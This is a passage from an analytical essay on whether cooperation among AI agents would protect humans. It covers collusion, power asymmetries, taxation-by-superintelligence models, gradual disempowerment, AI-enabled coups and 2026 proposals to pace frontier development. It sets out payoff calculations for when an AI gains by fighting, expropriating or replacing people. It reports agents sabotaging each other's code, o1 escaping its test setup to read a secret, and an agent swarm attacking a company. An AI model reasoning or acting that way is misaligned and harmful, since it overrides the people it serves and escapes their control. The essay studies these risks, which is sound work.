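Many current agents don't meet Drexler's conditions. The vending agents kept notes for a simulated year and knew who their competitors were, and a business would want its agents to do both. Sutton's agents would be even further from Drexler's design, since they would never stop learning from experience.

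### Constitutions, cats and the Amish

McCluskey was responding mainly to *Gaming the Future*, which proposes that many AIs could check each other like the branches of a government. He points out that the American constitution works only because politicians can collude only to a limited extent, and that AIs may be much better at it. They could exchange complex ideas directly instead of putting them into words, and negotiate in seconds what takes people days. He criticizes the book for giving little advice on how to prevent collusion.

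His comparison with cats shows what may happen to the side that is worse at cooperating. Cats have been very successful at getting people to feed them, pet them and take them to the vet. But even if people are fond of their own cats, they talk to each other about cats and have agreed to spay them, and cats have no way to take part in that discussion.

The Amish are a more hopeful example. They negotiate lower medical fees by promising not to sue, and the promise is credible because an Amish community will expel a member who sues. So a group with little power can get good terms if others trust its promises. But McCluskey notes that Amish communities died out in Europe, and he considers their position in North America fairly insecure.

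*Gaming the Future* also suggests that AIs with a single shared goal would repeat the failures of Soviet central planning. McCluskey disagrees. A company that pays its employees in shares gives them a common goal and can then give them more freedom in how they pursue it. The AIs in a bloc could likewise share a goal while competing to find the best way to achieve it. If he is right, people can't count on a bloc to collapse from inefficiency. He concludes that checks and balances between AIs would at best leave humans in a precarious position.

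### How different today's agents are

A few companies train the models that most AI agents use. If a thousand shops were split equally among four models, any two shops would have about a one in four chance of using the same model. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents built from one model may work together more easily than people do, because their aims conflict less. This is useful when the agents work for a person, but it is dangerous when they are supposed to check each other.

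Copies of a model can act alike even when they have many options. Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". But similar behavior doesn't always help the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which reduced their rewards. In one run on a shared computer system with limited capacity, agents sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted only 117.

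Copies with different instructions can also work against each other. Anthropic gave three agents running the same model control of one piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the conflicts ended in a truce, while most of those between older models ended by force or never ended. Some agents that made peace cleaned up the damage and asked a human to settle the matter, so an agreement between AIs doesn't have to exclude people.

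Similarity is a particular problem when people rely on AIs to catch each other's mistakes. McCluskey considers building many AIs that each roughly share human values, so that their errors cancel out, but he thinks it wildly optimistic to expect mostly unrelated errors. If 100 AIs had independent errors of the same typical size, the error in their average would be a tenth as large as a single AI's. If each pair's errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 71% as large, and adding more AIs would hardly reduce it. Anderson worries that something in a shared environment could make many copies misbehave at once, and he recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

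Using models from several companies provides some variety, as the range from 0% to 79% in Lee's markets shows, but doesn't guarantee competition. Owners can also make agents less alike by giving them different information, which reduced collusion in experiments by Keppo and colleagues. They see this as support for the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which targeted information sharing between competitors. Sutton's many minds would share a design but learn from separate experience. That may keep them from acting as one, but only if their owners don't pool the data, and companies that want better predictions or higher prices have good reason to pool it.

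## Whether cooperation survives large differences in power

People could do badly if AI agents became so capable that they gained almost nothing by dealing with people, even if the agents' owners kept them different enough to compete and no cartel formed. Sutton expects the most intelligent agents to gain resources and power over time, so the mutual benefit he relies on has to survive when one side is far stronger. Economists have a well-known reason to think it can.

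### What comparative advantage guarantees

In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The same is true of an AI and a person. Suppose that in an hour the AI can make 100 designs or 50 meals, while the person can make one design or two meals. The AI gives up two designs for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. She therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, although she is much slower at it.

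If they trade one design for one meal, the person can cook two meals in an hour and swap them for two designs, twice as many as she could have made herself in that time. The AI gives up two designs for the two meals, while cooking them itself would have meant making four fewer designs. Any exchange rate between half a design and two designs per meal leaves both better off. If the AI became a thousand times faster at both tasks, cooking a meal would still mean making two fewer designs, so the same trade would still benefit both.

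However, the benefit to the AI may be tiny. The AI takes 2.4 minutes to cook two meals and 1.2 minutes to make two designs, so an hour of the person's work saves it 72 seconds. An AI a thousand times faster would save 0.07 seconds, which is less time than it would spend agreeing on what the person should cook.

Ricardo's theorem also doesn't guarantee an income a person can live on. If an AI can make 50 meals an hour and another copy of it costs $1 an hour to run, its labor adds only 2 cents to the cost of a meal. Nobody will then pay a person who makes two meals an hour more than 4 cents an hour to cook. She could cook for herself instead, but she would need to rent a kitchen, and the AI can easily outbid her because it can make far more meals there.

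Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligences to cooperate with each other but not with people, uses horses to argue that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee the survival of the weaker party. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work after cars arrived, but many were slaughtered because that work was worth less than their hay. The theorem compares ways of using existing workers and leaves out the cost of keeping them alive.

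Matthew Barnett, who favors legal freedoms for AIs, is more hopeful about wages. He points out that the Amish earn money by selling novelties to people who have no special concern for the Amish. If the economy grew a thousandfold and buyers spent a thousandth of their income on things made by humans, people would earn as much in total as the whole economy produces today. One critic replied that this requires human labor to stay scarce. If even one person could copy herself digitally and chose to do so without limit, competition from the copies would push wages down to the cost of running a copy.

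Unlike horses, people can own things. Someone with enough shares in AI companies doesn't need a wage, as long as stronger agents let her keep the shares.

### When taking is better than trading

Suppose people and an AI have resources worth 100 between them, and peaceful trade leaves the AI with 60. If it fights, it gets all 100 if it wins and nothing if it loses, and the fight costs it 15 either way. With a probability *p* of winning, fighting is worth 100*p* − 15. That is better than trading when

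100*p* − 15 > 60,

or *p* > 0.75. An AI with a 70% chance of winning should trade, and one with an 80% chance should fight.

People could try to prevent the fight by offering the AI more. They must leave it at least 100*p* − 15 to remove its reason to attack, so they can keep at most 115 − 100*p*. The table shows how this maximum depends on the AI's strength and on how much the AI would lose by fighting.

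| AI's chance of winning | Most that people can keep if fighting costs the AI 15 | Most that people can keep if fighting costs the AI 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 51 |
| 75% | 40 | 26 |
| 95% | 20 | 6 |
| 100% | 15 | 1 |

Peace can therefore last even as its terms get steadily worse for people. If the AI is sure to win a war, people can keep only as much as the AI would lose by fighting it. Another of Barnett's critics extended this reasoning, arguing that if people become weak enough, AIs could offer them a painless death in return for not resisting, and both sides might prefer that to a war.

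People are safer if the AI needs them. If 30 of the 100 comes from work that people would do in future, and a war would end that work, victory is worth only 70. Fighting would then bring the AI at most 55, so an AI that gets 60 from trade has no reason to attack even if it is certain to win. The weaker side is protected by the damage it can do and by the value that would be lost with it, but both are likely to shrink as AIs become more capable.

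### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice*, part of a 1751 book on morals, the philosopher David Hume considered what happens when the weaker side can do no damage at all. He imagined a rational species living among humans, so weak in body and mind that it could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought people would be obliged, out of humanity, to treat these creatures gently, but that the creatures would have no rights or property and would have to give up whatever people wanted.

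Hume thought people follow rules of justice, such as keeping promises and respecting property, because everyone benefits when they do. He tested this by imagining different circumstances. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would have invented property. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever will keep them afloat, whoever owns it. And if one side is so strong that it never suffers for breaking the rules, it gains nothing by keeping them.

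*Hume on Resentment*, a commentary on this passage, emphasizes that the creatures are rational enough to obey orders and resent their position. They still have no part in making the rules and get no benefit from them. Being useful would not help them much. Hume describes the relationship as one of command and obedience, and people treat slaves and farm animals this way even though both are useful. Usefulness gives the strong a reason to keep the weak alive, but not to let them own anything or leave.

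Large differences in power are a serious problem for cooperation that rests on self-interest alone. In Sutton's ideal society, agents help each other purely for mutual benefit. An agent that strictly followed this principle would have no reason to respect people who could neither hurt it nor refuse to work for it. Hume's imagined creatures, who are too weak to resist humans, depend on human compassion, and alignment researchers are trying to give AIs compassion toward people.

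Hume's real examples are less bleak than his imaginary one. He wrote that Europeans' much greater power tempted them to imagine that Native Americans were in the position of his creatures, and that Europeans abandoned justice and even humanity in treating them. Many nations also denied women all property, and men acting together were strong enough to maintain this. But Hume thought women commonly used charm and persuasion to break up the men's "confederacy" and win a share of their rights. A weak group can therefore do better than its strength suggests if some members of the strong group take its side. People facing powerful AIs would need some of the AIs to want to be their allies.

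### The price of a little sunlight

Some optimists think a superintelligence would leave people alone because the solar system contains far more resources than it could need. This resembles Hume's case of plenty, in which nobody bothers to take anything from anyone else. In 2024 Yudkowsky argued that this abundance wouldn't save Earth.

A much more powerful AI might not leave people the sunlight they need, even if it would lose very little. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he doesn't give it to everyone who wants it. People couldn't rely on buying the sunlight either.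 Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if he couldn't get one for less elsewhere, and an AI could probably produce more with the sunlight than people could offer in exchange.

The argument depends on at least one AI always wanting a little more. Yudkowsky expects this because companies profit from AIs that don't give up. In a 2024 security test, for example, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, started the server itself and read the secret it had been looking for. Yudkowsky thinks a company that built an AI happy with one solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build another.

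Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system doesn't protect people from an agent that doesn't care about them and always wants more. But an AI would need very little concern for people to spare them. If it was willing to give up a billionth of its resources for them, it would leave the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth. An agent needs far more concern than that to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about people would spare them, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build one. Faint concern could also be unpleasant for people if the AI had its own ideas about how they should live.

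### What keeps unequal parties at peace

Barnett replied to Yudkowsky that workers regularly earn more than $77 from billionaires, and that some countries with almost no armed forces don't get invaded. He thinks this is usually because compromise leaves the strong better off than war, not because they are generous. He argues that AIs will enter a world that already has laws and property, and that unlike animals they will be able to negotiate and sign contracts with people, so they could get rich within the existing system without overthrowing it.

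These examples show that unequal parties can live in peace, but in each case other parties help keep the peace. A worker cheated by Arnault's company can go to court, and Arnault isn't strong enough to defy the French state. Iceland has no army, but it belongs to NATO. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a coalition of much stronger countries drove it out. Modern states also have less to gain from invading a rich country, because much of its wealth is what its people know and do, which an invader can't simply carry away. This protects people from AIs only as long as AIs need human skills.

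Barnett expects AIs to enforce the law on each other, under legal systems that grow out of today's. He doesn't expect human courts to restrain superintelligences. He also thinks AIs would have trouble uniting against people, because most AIs won't be superintelligent. He expects there to be AIs of every level of ability, because greater intelligence takes more computing power and companies will run cheaper AIs for simple jobs. An AI that helped to rob people for being weak would set a precedent that stronger AIs could use against it. Barnett suggests that people similarly protect the elderly partly because they expect to become old themselves. Today's most capable AI may have reason to support a rule that protects the less capable, because newer AIs will soon surpass it.

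One of his critics thought this underestimated advanced AIs. If AIs produce everything and people only consume, the AIs as a group would gain by cutting people off, and very capable agents should be able to agree on how to do it. They might also be able to predict, better than any human government could, that the precedent would never hurt them. An AI that can upgrade itself needn't fear old age, and a rule protecting "older AIs" doesn't have to cover people.

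Barnett answers that AIs might divide along other lines, such as workers against owners of property. That would do little to protect people who could no longer earn wages and lived on their investments, because they would all be owners. He also hopes that people will eventually upgrade their own intelligence, which would reduce the inequality. The same critic agrees that this might happen but expects it to take a long time, because people would have to learn how to do it without damaging their values, while AIs kept advancing rapidly.

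### A superintelligence that prefers taxation

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues that self-interest would restrain even an AI that nobody could punish. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants people's zinc to make paperclips. He then removes people's protections one at a time.

At first, people can still punish theft, for example by fining the AI or cutting off its electricity. The AI then buys its zinc instead of stealing it, provided that the threat is believable. People have to be better off punishing a theft than putting up with it, or the AI will expect them to do nothing.

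Next, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas and people can move there. Suppose it can take 100 from people at once, after which many leave and it collects 20 a round. Or it can take 60 in every round, which is little enough that they stay. With a discount factor of δ, taking less is at least as good when

60/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 20δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

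δ ≥ (100 − 60)/(100 − 20) = 0.5.

Thompson then considers an AI with no rivals. People can't leave, but if the AI takes everything they stop working hard, so its later income still falls. The condition stays the same, and a patient AI takes a regular share instead of everything. Thompson bases this on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that a secure dictator has a reason to keep his subjects productive. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and needn't die.

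Finally, he considers an AI with only one chance to take anything. People can protect themselves by making just enough to live on, which isn't worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance. If trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 40, it will pay as long as it values a payoff in the next period at least 80% as much as the same payoff now. The idea comes from research on villagers who traded with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

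Thompson concludes that disaster requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is impatient. But people don't do well in all the cases where he expects them to avoid disaster. If they can't punish the AI but can escape it, or can do neither but it is patient, it takes as much as it can without driving them away or discouraging them from working, and gives nothing in return. By his payoffs, people do better when all three conditions hold, which he calls the bleakest case, than under a permanent ruler. This is because only the bleakest case lets them refuse to work, whereas an AI strong enough to tax everyone might also be able to force them to work.

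Thompson accepts that his reasoning covers slavery. He thinks a patient owner would provide food, medical care and education if these increased output, so its self-interest would limit its cruelty. But many Caribbean sugar planters worked enslaved people to death because they could buy others cheaply.

Cheap replacements are also the main problem for the rest of the argument. Thompson assumes that the AI values what people produce, because its own time is better spent on harder work. Suppose instead that the AI, which collects 60 a round from people, can spend 200 once on machines that will produce 80 a round from the same mines, starting in the next round. The machines bring in an extra 20 a round, which is worth 20δ/(1 − δ) in total. They are worth buying when

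20δ/(1 − δ) > 200,

or when δ is above about 0.91. An impatient AI would keep the people, while a patient one would replace them. Patience protects people only while they are hard to replace. In much the same way, people look after bees partly because crops need pollinating, and a cheap pollinating drone would weaken that reason.

In his conclusion, Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, but its pollution might harm them, and he suggests that they could pay it to pollute less. That would work only if people had something the AI wanted, and he has assumed that it doesn't rely on anything they provide.

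### Losing influence without an attack

Thompson ends with Adam Smith's remark that people get their dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not from his kindness. *The benevolence of the butcher* uses the same remark to support the opposite conclusion. The butcher serves customers because he needs their money. Machines have so far made workers more productive, so the owners of the machines have needed workers, but AI could replace workers altogether. In the essay's scenario, about 10,000 people own all the AIs and robots, trade with each other and leave everyone else to cope alone. The people left out could do little about it, since a strike is useless when nobody wants the strikers' labor, and an army of robots won't change sides out of sympathy. This could happen even if the AIs were perfectly aligned with their owners.

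In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a broader version of this danger, which they call gradual disempowerment. Economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they have needed people to work, buy things, pay taxes, fight and obey. As AI takes over more of these roles, these systems can gradually stop serving people, even if no AI attacks anyone or tries to seize power.

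When people lose influence in one area, they become more likely to lose it in others. A government that collects most of its revenue from a dozen AI companies will listen to them more carefully than to citizens whose incomes it pays. The companies can then get laws passed that favor further automation. If AI also produces most of what people read and watch, it may influence whether they see anything wrong with this.

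*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a reason people might be unable to reverse the process. Institutions treat human judgment as a slow and expensive step, so they skip it. The people who used to make those judgments lose practice and standing, which makes skipping them seem even more reasonable the next time. Eventually people still have the vote and formal authority, but no longer know enough to challenge the machines' decisions. For example, a welfare office might keep one official to approve 10,000 automated decisions in an eight-hour day, which would give her about three seconds for each.

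The change could begin before AIs compete with people directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AIs. A team that works faster can win business from people working alone, even if its results don't reflect what its human members value. Less and less work would then reflect human values, even though a person took part in all of it.

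### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out human resistance. In his reading, they include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that slides into catastrophe with no serious opposition. In real societies, people notice what new technology is doing to them, argue about it and organize to change its course. He expects that merely anticipating very advanced AI could set off major social conflict, which might slow the technology, redirect it or cause disasters of its own.

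The objection is most convincing for the near future, while companies and governments still depend on workers and taxpayers. Once they no longer do, resistance is harder to organize and easier to ignore. The outcome may therefore depend on whether people act before they lose their leverage. Norway and Saudi Arabia both get much of their public revenue from oil, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens' taxes, although Norway still needs its citizens' work.

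*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions the economic part of the argument. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are human. AIs could invest their money for them. Even if AIs earned wages, competition among copies might keep those wages low, or governments could tax them. People with money would still decide what AIs produced for them, including films and news.

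The same notes also give reasons to doubt that the most powerful people would lose control if their AIs were loyal and truthful. The leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few companies would hear that they were about to lose power. They would be few enough to strike a deal, and their AIs could help. On this view, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, provided that developers have solved the technical side of alignment.

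However, most people have little capital. If a few thousand owners kept their influence and eight billion other people lost theirs, humanity as a whole would still be in charge, as the critics say, but that would make little difference to the eight billion. They would be in the position of Hume's creatures, with other humans as their masters. An owner's compassion might well be more reliable than an AI's, and a tax on a vast economy could make everyone comfortable at little cost to the owners, but the people who received the money would have no way to insist on it.

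*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a scenario in which everyone loses. About 20 leading AI companies compete, and firms do better if they sometimes let AIs pursue worthless goals of their own. People adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable, and prefer AIs that don't challenge those beliefs. Those who object use AI less and gradually lose their share of the economy. The notes treat this as possible but not as the most likely danger, partly because people would have years to notice it and could ask AIs for help.

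### Copies, speed and computing power

One remedy would be to give everyone a loyal AI to represent their interests. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks this would help, but not enough, because companies and governments would have AI representatives too. A person who sues a large corporation today faces better lawyers than her own, but because they are human, she can sometimes outsmart them. In the future, her cheap model might face the best model available, running with as much computing time as the corporation was willing to buy.

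Computing power can create an advantage even when both sides use the same model, because the richer side can run more copies. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of finding a weakness in a contract in one day. A person with one copy will probably find nothing that day, while a company with 500 copies has about a 99% chance of finding a weakness if the copies' instructions differ enough to make their attempts independent.

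Speed has a similar effect. If a person takes a day to consider an offer, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast can do the equivalent of more than three months of preparation in that time. Kulveit adds that a corporation's AIs can all work toward one aim and share everything they know, whereas the AIs of a million citizens would have to reconcile a million different aims. He concludes that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to keep its citizens powerful.

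Differences in wealth can also grow quickly. If two owners start with the same amount and one earns 10% a year while the other earns 5%, the first will be about ten times as rich after 50 years. Large investors often get opportunities that small ones don't, and AI could add to that advantage if better AI advice costs more.

Inequality among AIs matters even to people who own none, because rivalry between AIs of similar strength is one of the few things that could protect people once they are weak. Thompson's second case works only if a rival can shelter those who flee. Suppose an AI's chance of beating a rival equals its share of their combined computing power. With the payoffs used earlier, it gains by fighting once its share is above 75%, which means it has more than three times the rival's computing power. If they start equal, and one doubles its computing power every year while the other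 increases its own by 50%, the leader will pass that point in less than four years. It will then have a reason to conquer its rival, which would leave people without a rival AI to shelter them.

Open research like Sutton's wouldn't close this gap, because an owner with three times the hardware can run three times as many copies of a free program. The cheap, low-power machines that he hopes to build could narrow it, but a rich owner could still buy far more of them than a poor one.

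### Whether Sutton can keep both premises

Sutton predicts that the most intelligent agents will gain power, and hopes that agents with different goals will cooperate. These views are compatible if the agents are AIs of similar strength. Each could hurt the others and might know things the others didn't, so they could have good reasons to keep their agreements with each other.

The two views conflict when applied to people, because an AI that grows stronger becomes more likely to win a fight with them, loses less by fighting and needs their work less. Sutton's belief that the world is too big for any one mind doesn't show that an AI would need people, since the other minds it relied on could be its own copies.

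He could answer that people should use their present strength to secure their future. While AIs still need them, people might acquire shares in AI companies or make contracts with AIs like those Salib and Goldstein propose. But once people could no longer enforce these arrangements themselves, the arrangements would last only if AIs wanted to keep them. Sharing a system of law with people, as Hanson suggests, might give AIs a reason to. Otherwise AIs would have to care about people, which would require the alignment work that Sutton counts as a form of control.

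Sutton told Patel that succession could have bad outcomes as well as good ones, and he doesn't think people are entitled to keep their place. Someone can believe in both succession and cooperation if they accept that people may lose out. But then cooperation among AIs could succeed completely while people lost nearly everything.

Sutton's wish for voluntary change wouldn't protect people much either. If an AI is certain to win a war but would lose 15 of the 100 units at stake by fighting, people may agree to live on 15, but only because they would otherwise get nothing. His succession premise therefore undermines his cooperation premise as a promise of safety for people. To fix this, he would have to explain why agents that no longer need people would still let them refuse.

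## Whether central control is the greater danger

People who can't defend themselves against stronger agents may want a powerful authority to protect them. Sutton thinks such an authority would be the greater danger, because it would abuse its power or become rigid. Economists and researchers who study coups have argued against central control more rigorously than he has. The case for having some authority is also strong, and a 2026 dispute over slowing AI development tested both arguments in practice.

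### What no planner can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that nobody has all the knowledge needed to run an economy. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Such facts concern one place, go out of date within days and rarely reach a statistical office.

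Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and buyers everywhere use less, though most never learn why. A planner would have to hear of the change, work out who could most easily do without tin, and tell them.

A body that chose the goals of every AI would need to know what people want in millions of situations they have never described to it. If it told every AI tutor to teach reading the same way, the method would fail some children, and no tutor would be free to discover a better one.

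Another economist, Oskar Lange, replied in 1967 that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. AI makes his claim more plausible, because it can read far more local reports than any ministry. But people discover much of what they know only by trying things, and a planner would also have to keep up with the AI agents that everyone else was using.

Hayek's argument is much weaker against general prohibitions. A regulator needs very little local knowledge to forbid AI systems from helping anyone make smallpox. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that a state could ban certain poisons or limit working hours without destroying competition, and that prices fail to account for harms such as factory smoke.

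### One mistake for everyone

Suppose whoever chooses an AI's goals has a 1% chance each year of making a disastrous mistake. If one authority chooses for everyone, there is a 1% chance each year that everyone suffers. If 100 developers choose separately, each for a hundredth of the population, about one of them a year will make such a mistake. The expected number of victims is the same, but the other 99 developers' systems still work, and the victims can adopt their methods.

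The comparison reverses if one developer's mistake can harm everyone, as an escaped virus could. The chance that at least one of the 100 developers makes such a mistake in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with 1% for the single authority. Each developer would have to cut its risk to about 0.01% for the group to be as safe as the single authority. So whether central control is safer depends heavily on how far the harm from one failure spreads.

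Accidents aren't the only concern. A single authority is also worth capturing, and whoever captures it has no reason to correct the "mistake".

### How a few people could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a state have always needed many others to help them, and soldiers and officials can refuse. AI could make those helpers unnecessary. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

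- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally.
- Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army or a government later relies on. Those systems might pass it on to the next generation if they help to train it.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

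A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If each participant has a 5% chance of exposing it, a plot with 50 people stays secret about 8% of the time, compared with 77% for a plot with five.

This is a much stronger argument than Sutton's general remarks about authoritarians. It counts against putting all advanced AI development into one national project, since the people in charge would have sole access from the start. But a private company could reach the same position by winning an unregulated race. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, ranks AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centers and may influence hundreds of millions of users.

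The remedies also fit badly with Sutton's position. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to check the systems for hidden loyalties, and several bodies to share access to the most powerful abilities. Sharing access is decentralization, but training an AI to refuse is alignment and checking it for loyalties is oversight. Alignment matters even more for robots than for human soldiers, because identical robots would probably all obey an illegal order or all refuse it.

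### When dangerous abilities spread

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about the opposite extreme. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Nuclear bombs turned out to be much harder to build, but nobody knew this in advance.

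Bostrom hypothesizes that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts: states can't reliably prevent crimes, no global body can make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. Sutton regards different goals as a source of gain, but Bostrom thinks they guarantee that someone will want to use technology that could cause such devastation.

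If a million people had such an ability and one in 100,000 of them would use it in a given year, an attack that year would be almost certain. If only a thousand people had it, the chance would be about 1%. AI systems that can explain how to make a weapon, or do the work themselves, give more people that ability.

Bostrom considers extreme remedies, including requiring everyone to wear a device that constantly films and records them. He recognizes that a tyrant could use such a system, and he claims only that his hypothesis might be true. If it is, the surveillance needed to prevent devastation would also make the seizure of power that Davidson and colleagues fear much easier to complete and very hard to reverse.

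### Defence as an alternative to policing

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, wants to avoid that choice. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, software mathematically proven to be secure, and systems that help people judge claims without a central censor. He compares these technologies to Switzerland's mountains, which made the country hard to conquer and helped it govern itself.

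If ten people a year attempt an attack and defences stop 99% of attempts, the chance that one gets through falls from near certainty to about 10% a year, but it is still 63% over ten years. To cut the yearly risk to 1%, defences would have to stop 99.9% of attempts. Defences work best against attacks that cause limited damage when they succeed, and are least adequate against the black ball.

AI is already helping with defence against hackers. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems in autumn 2026, and that its models found many of them. Biological defence is slower because people have to install air filters. It is also a public good, so governments would probably have to pay for much of it. But paying for filters gives governments far less power than filming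 everyone does.

### Slowing down alone

Defence and safety research both need time, but companies find it hard to give each other time. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter which warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results. The letter said that competition put each company and country under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

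Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the slowdown itself, because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, limits that companies in democracies would set jointly, with government support, and coordination with authoritarian states where possible.

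David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, answered that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He also told CBS that safety is up to developers and that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He is right that a company can slow itself down. Anthropic soon postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable models for the first 14 days after training it.

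These steps also show how little a company is prepared to do alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) notes that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. It also cites a finding by METR, the evaluator working inside Anthropic, that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Even if the newest model provided all of that help, a company would lose about 45 days of progress by going without it for 90 days, and about a week by going without it for 14. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader can lose a week and keep most of its lead, but it might lose much of that lead with the longer wait unless its rivals waited too.

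The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the approach is much too timid. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing to 85 km/h, although the driver ought to stop.

Amodei believes that good practices can spread without an authority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice, an effect he compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that applicants sometimes praise a practice because they want the job. He also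 points out that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which makes others race too. Recruitment may spread a better way of testing models, but it is unlikely to persuade a company to give up its lead.

### What Amodei's plan would centralize

The second essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require them to assess each frontier model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, submit to outside testing, admit evaluators, and wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. An agency could also block a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

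The agency's power to block training runs is the most centralizing part of the plan. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes it as close to requiring a licence to train, because the agency could stop a run even without an imminent danger. An official who wanted to help one company could delay its rivals. The plan would also tighten controls on exports to China, which would keep the most advanced AI in fewer countries.

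Much of the control over AI would stay dispersed. No agency would choose AI systems' goals or run the companies. Amodei had earlier considered capping the compute used for research, but now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. Injured people could still sue a company that had complied with every rule, and states could pass stricter laws than the federal government. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a narrower role for the states, with federal law overriding state law on the specific safety functions it covered.

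Views on overriding state AI laws don't follow the usual sides. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered one federal bill the best safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. A federal law that stopped every state from regulating AI would concentrate decisions in Washington even if the federal government then regulated very little.

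The plan's effect also depends on what power the government already has. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them (Masnick, 2026). Someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. The executive branch could therefore take a leading model off the market before Congress had passed anything like Amodei's law. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a defined procedure, so that it isn't arbitrary or secret. If courts enforced that procedure, such a law could restrain the government as well as the companies.

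On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders published one that called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Parekh, the essay specified no role for government and no means of enforcement. The proposal would concentrate less power in the state, but a company that expected its rivals to break the limits would have little reason to follow them.

### Who would hold the brake

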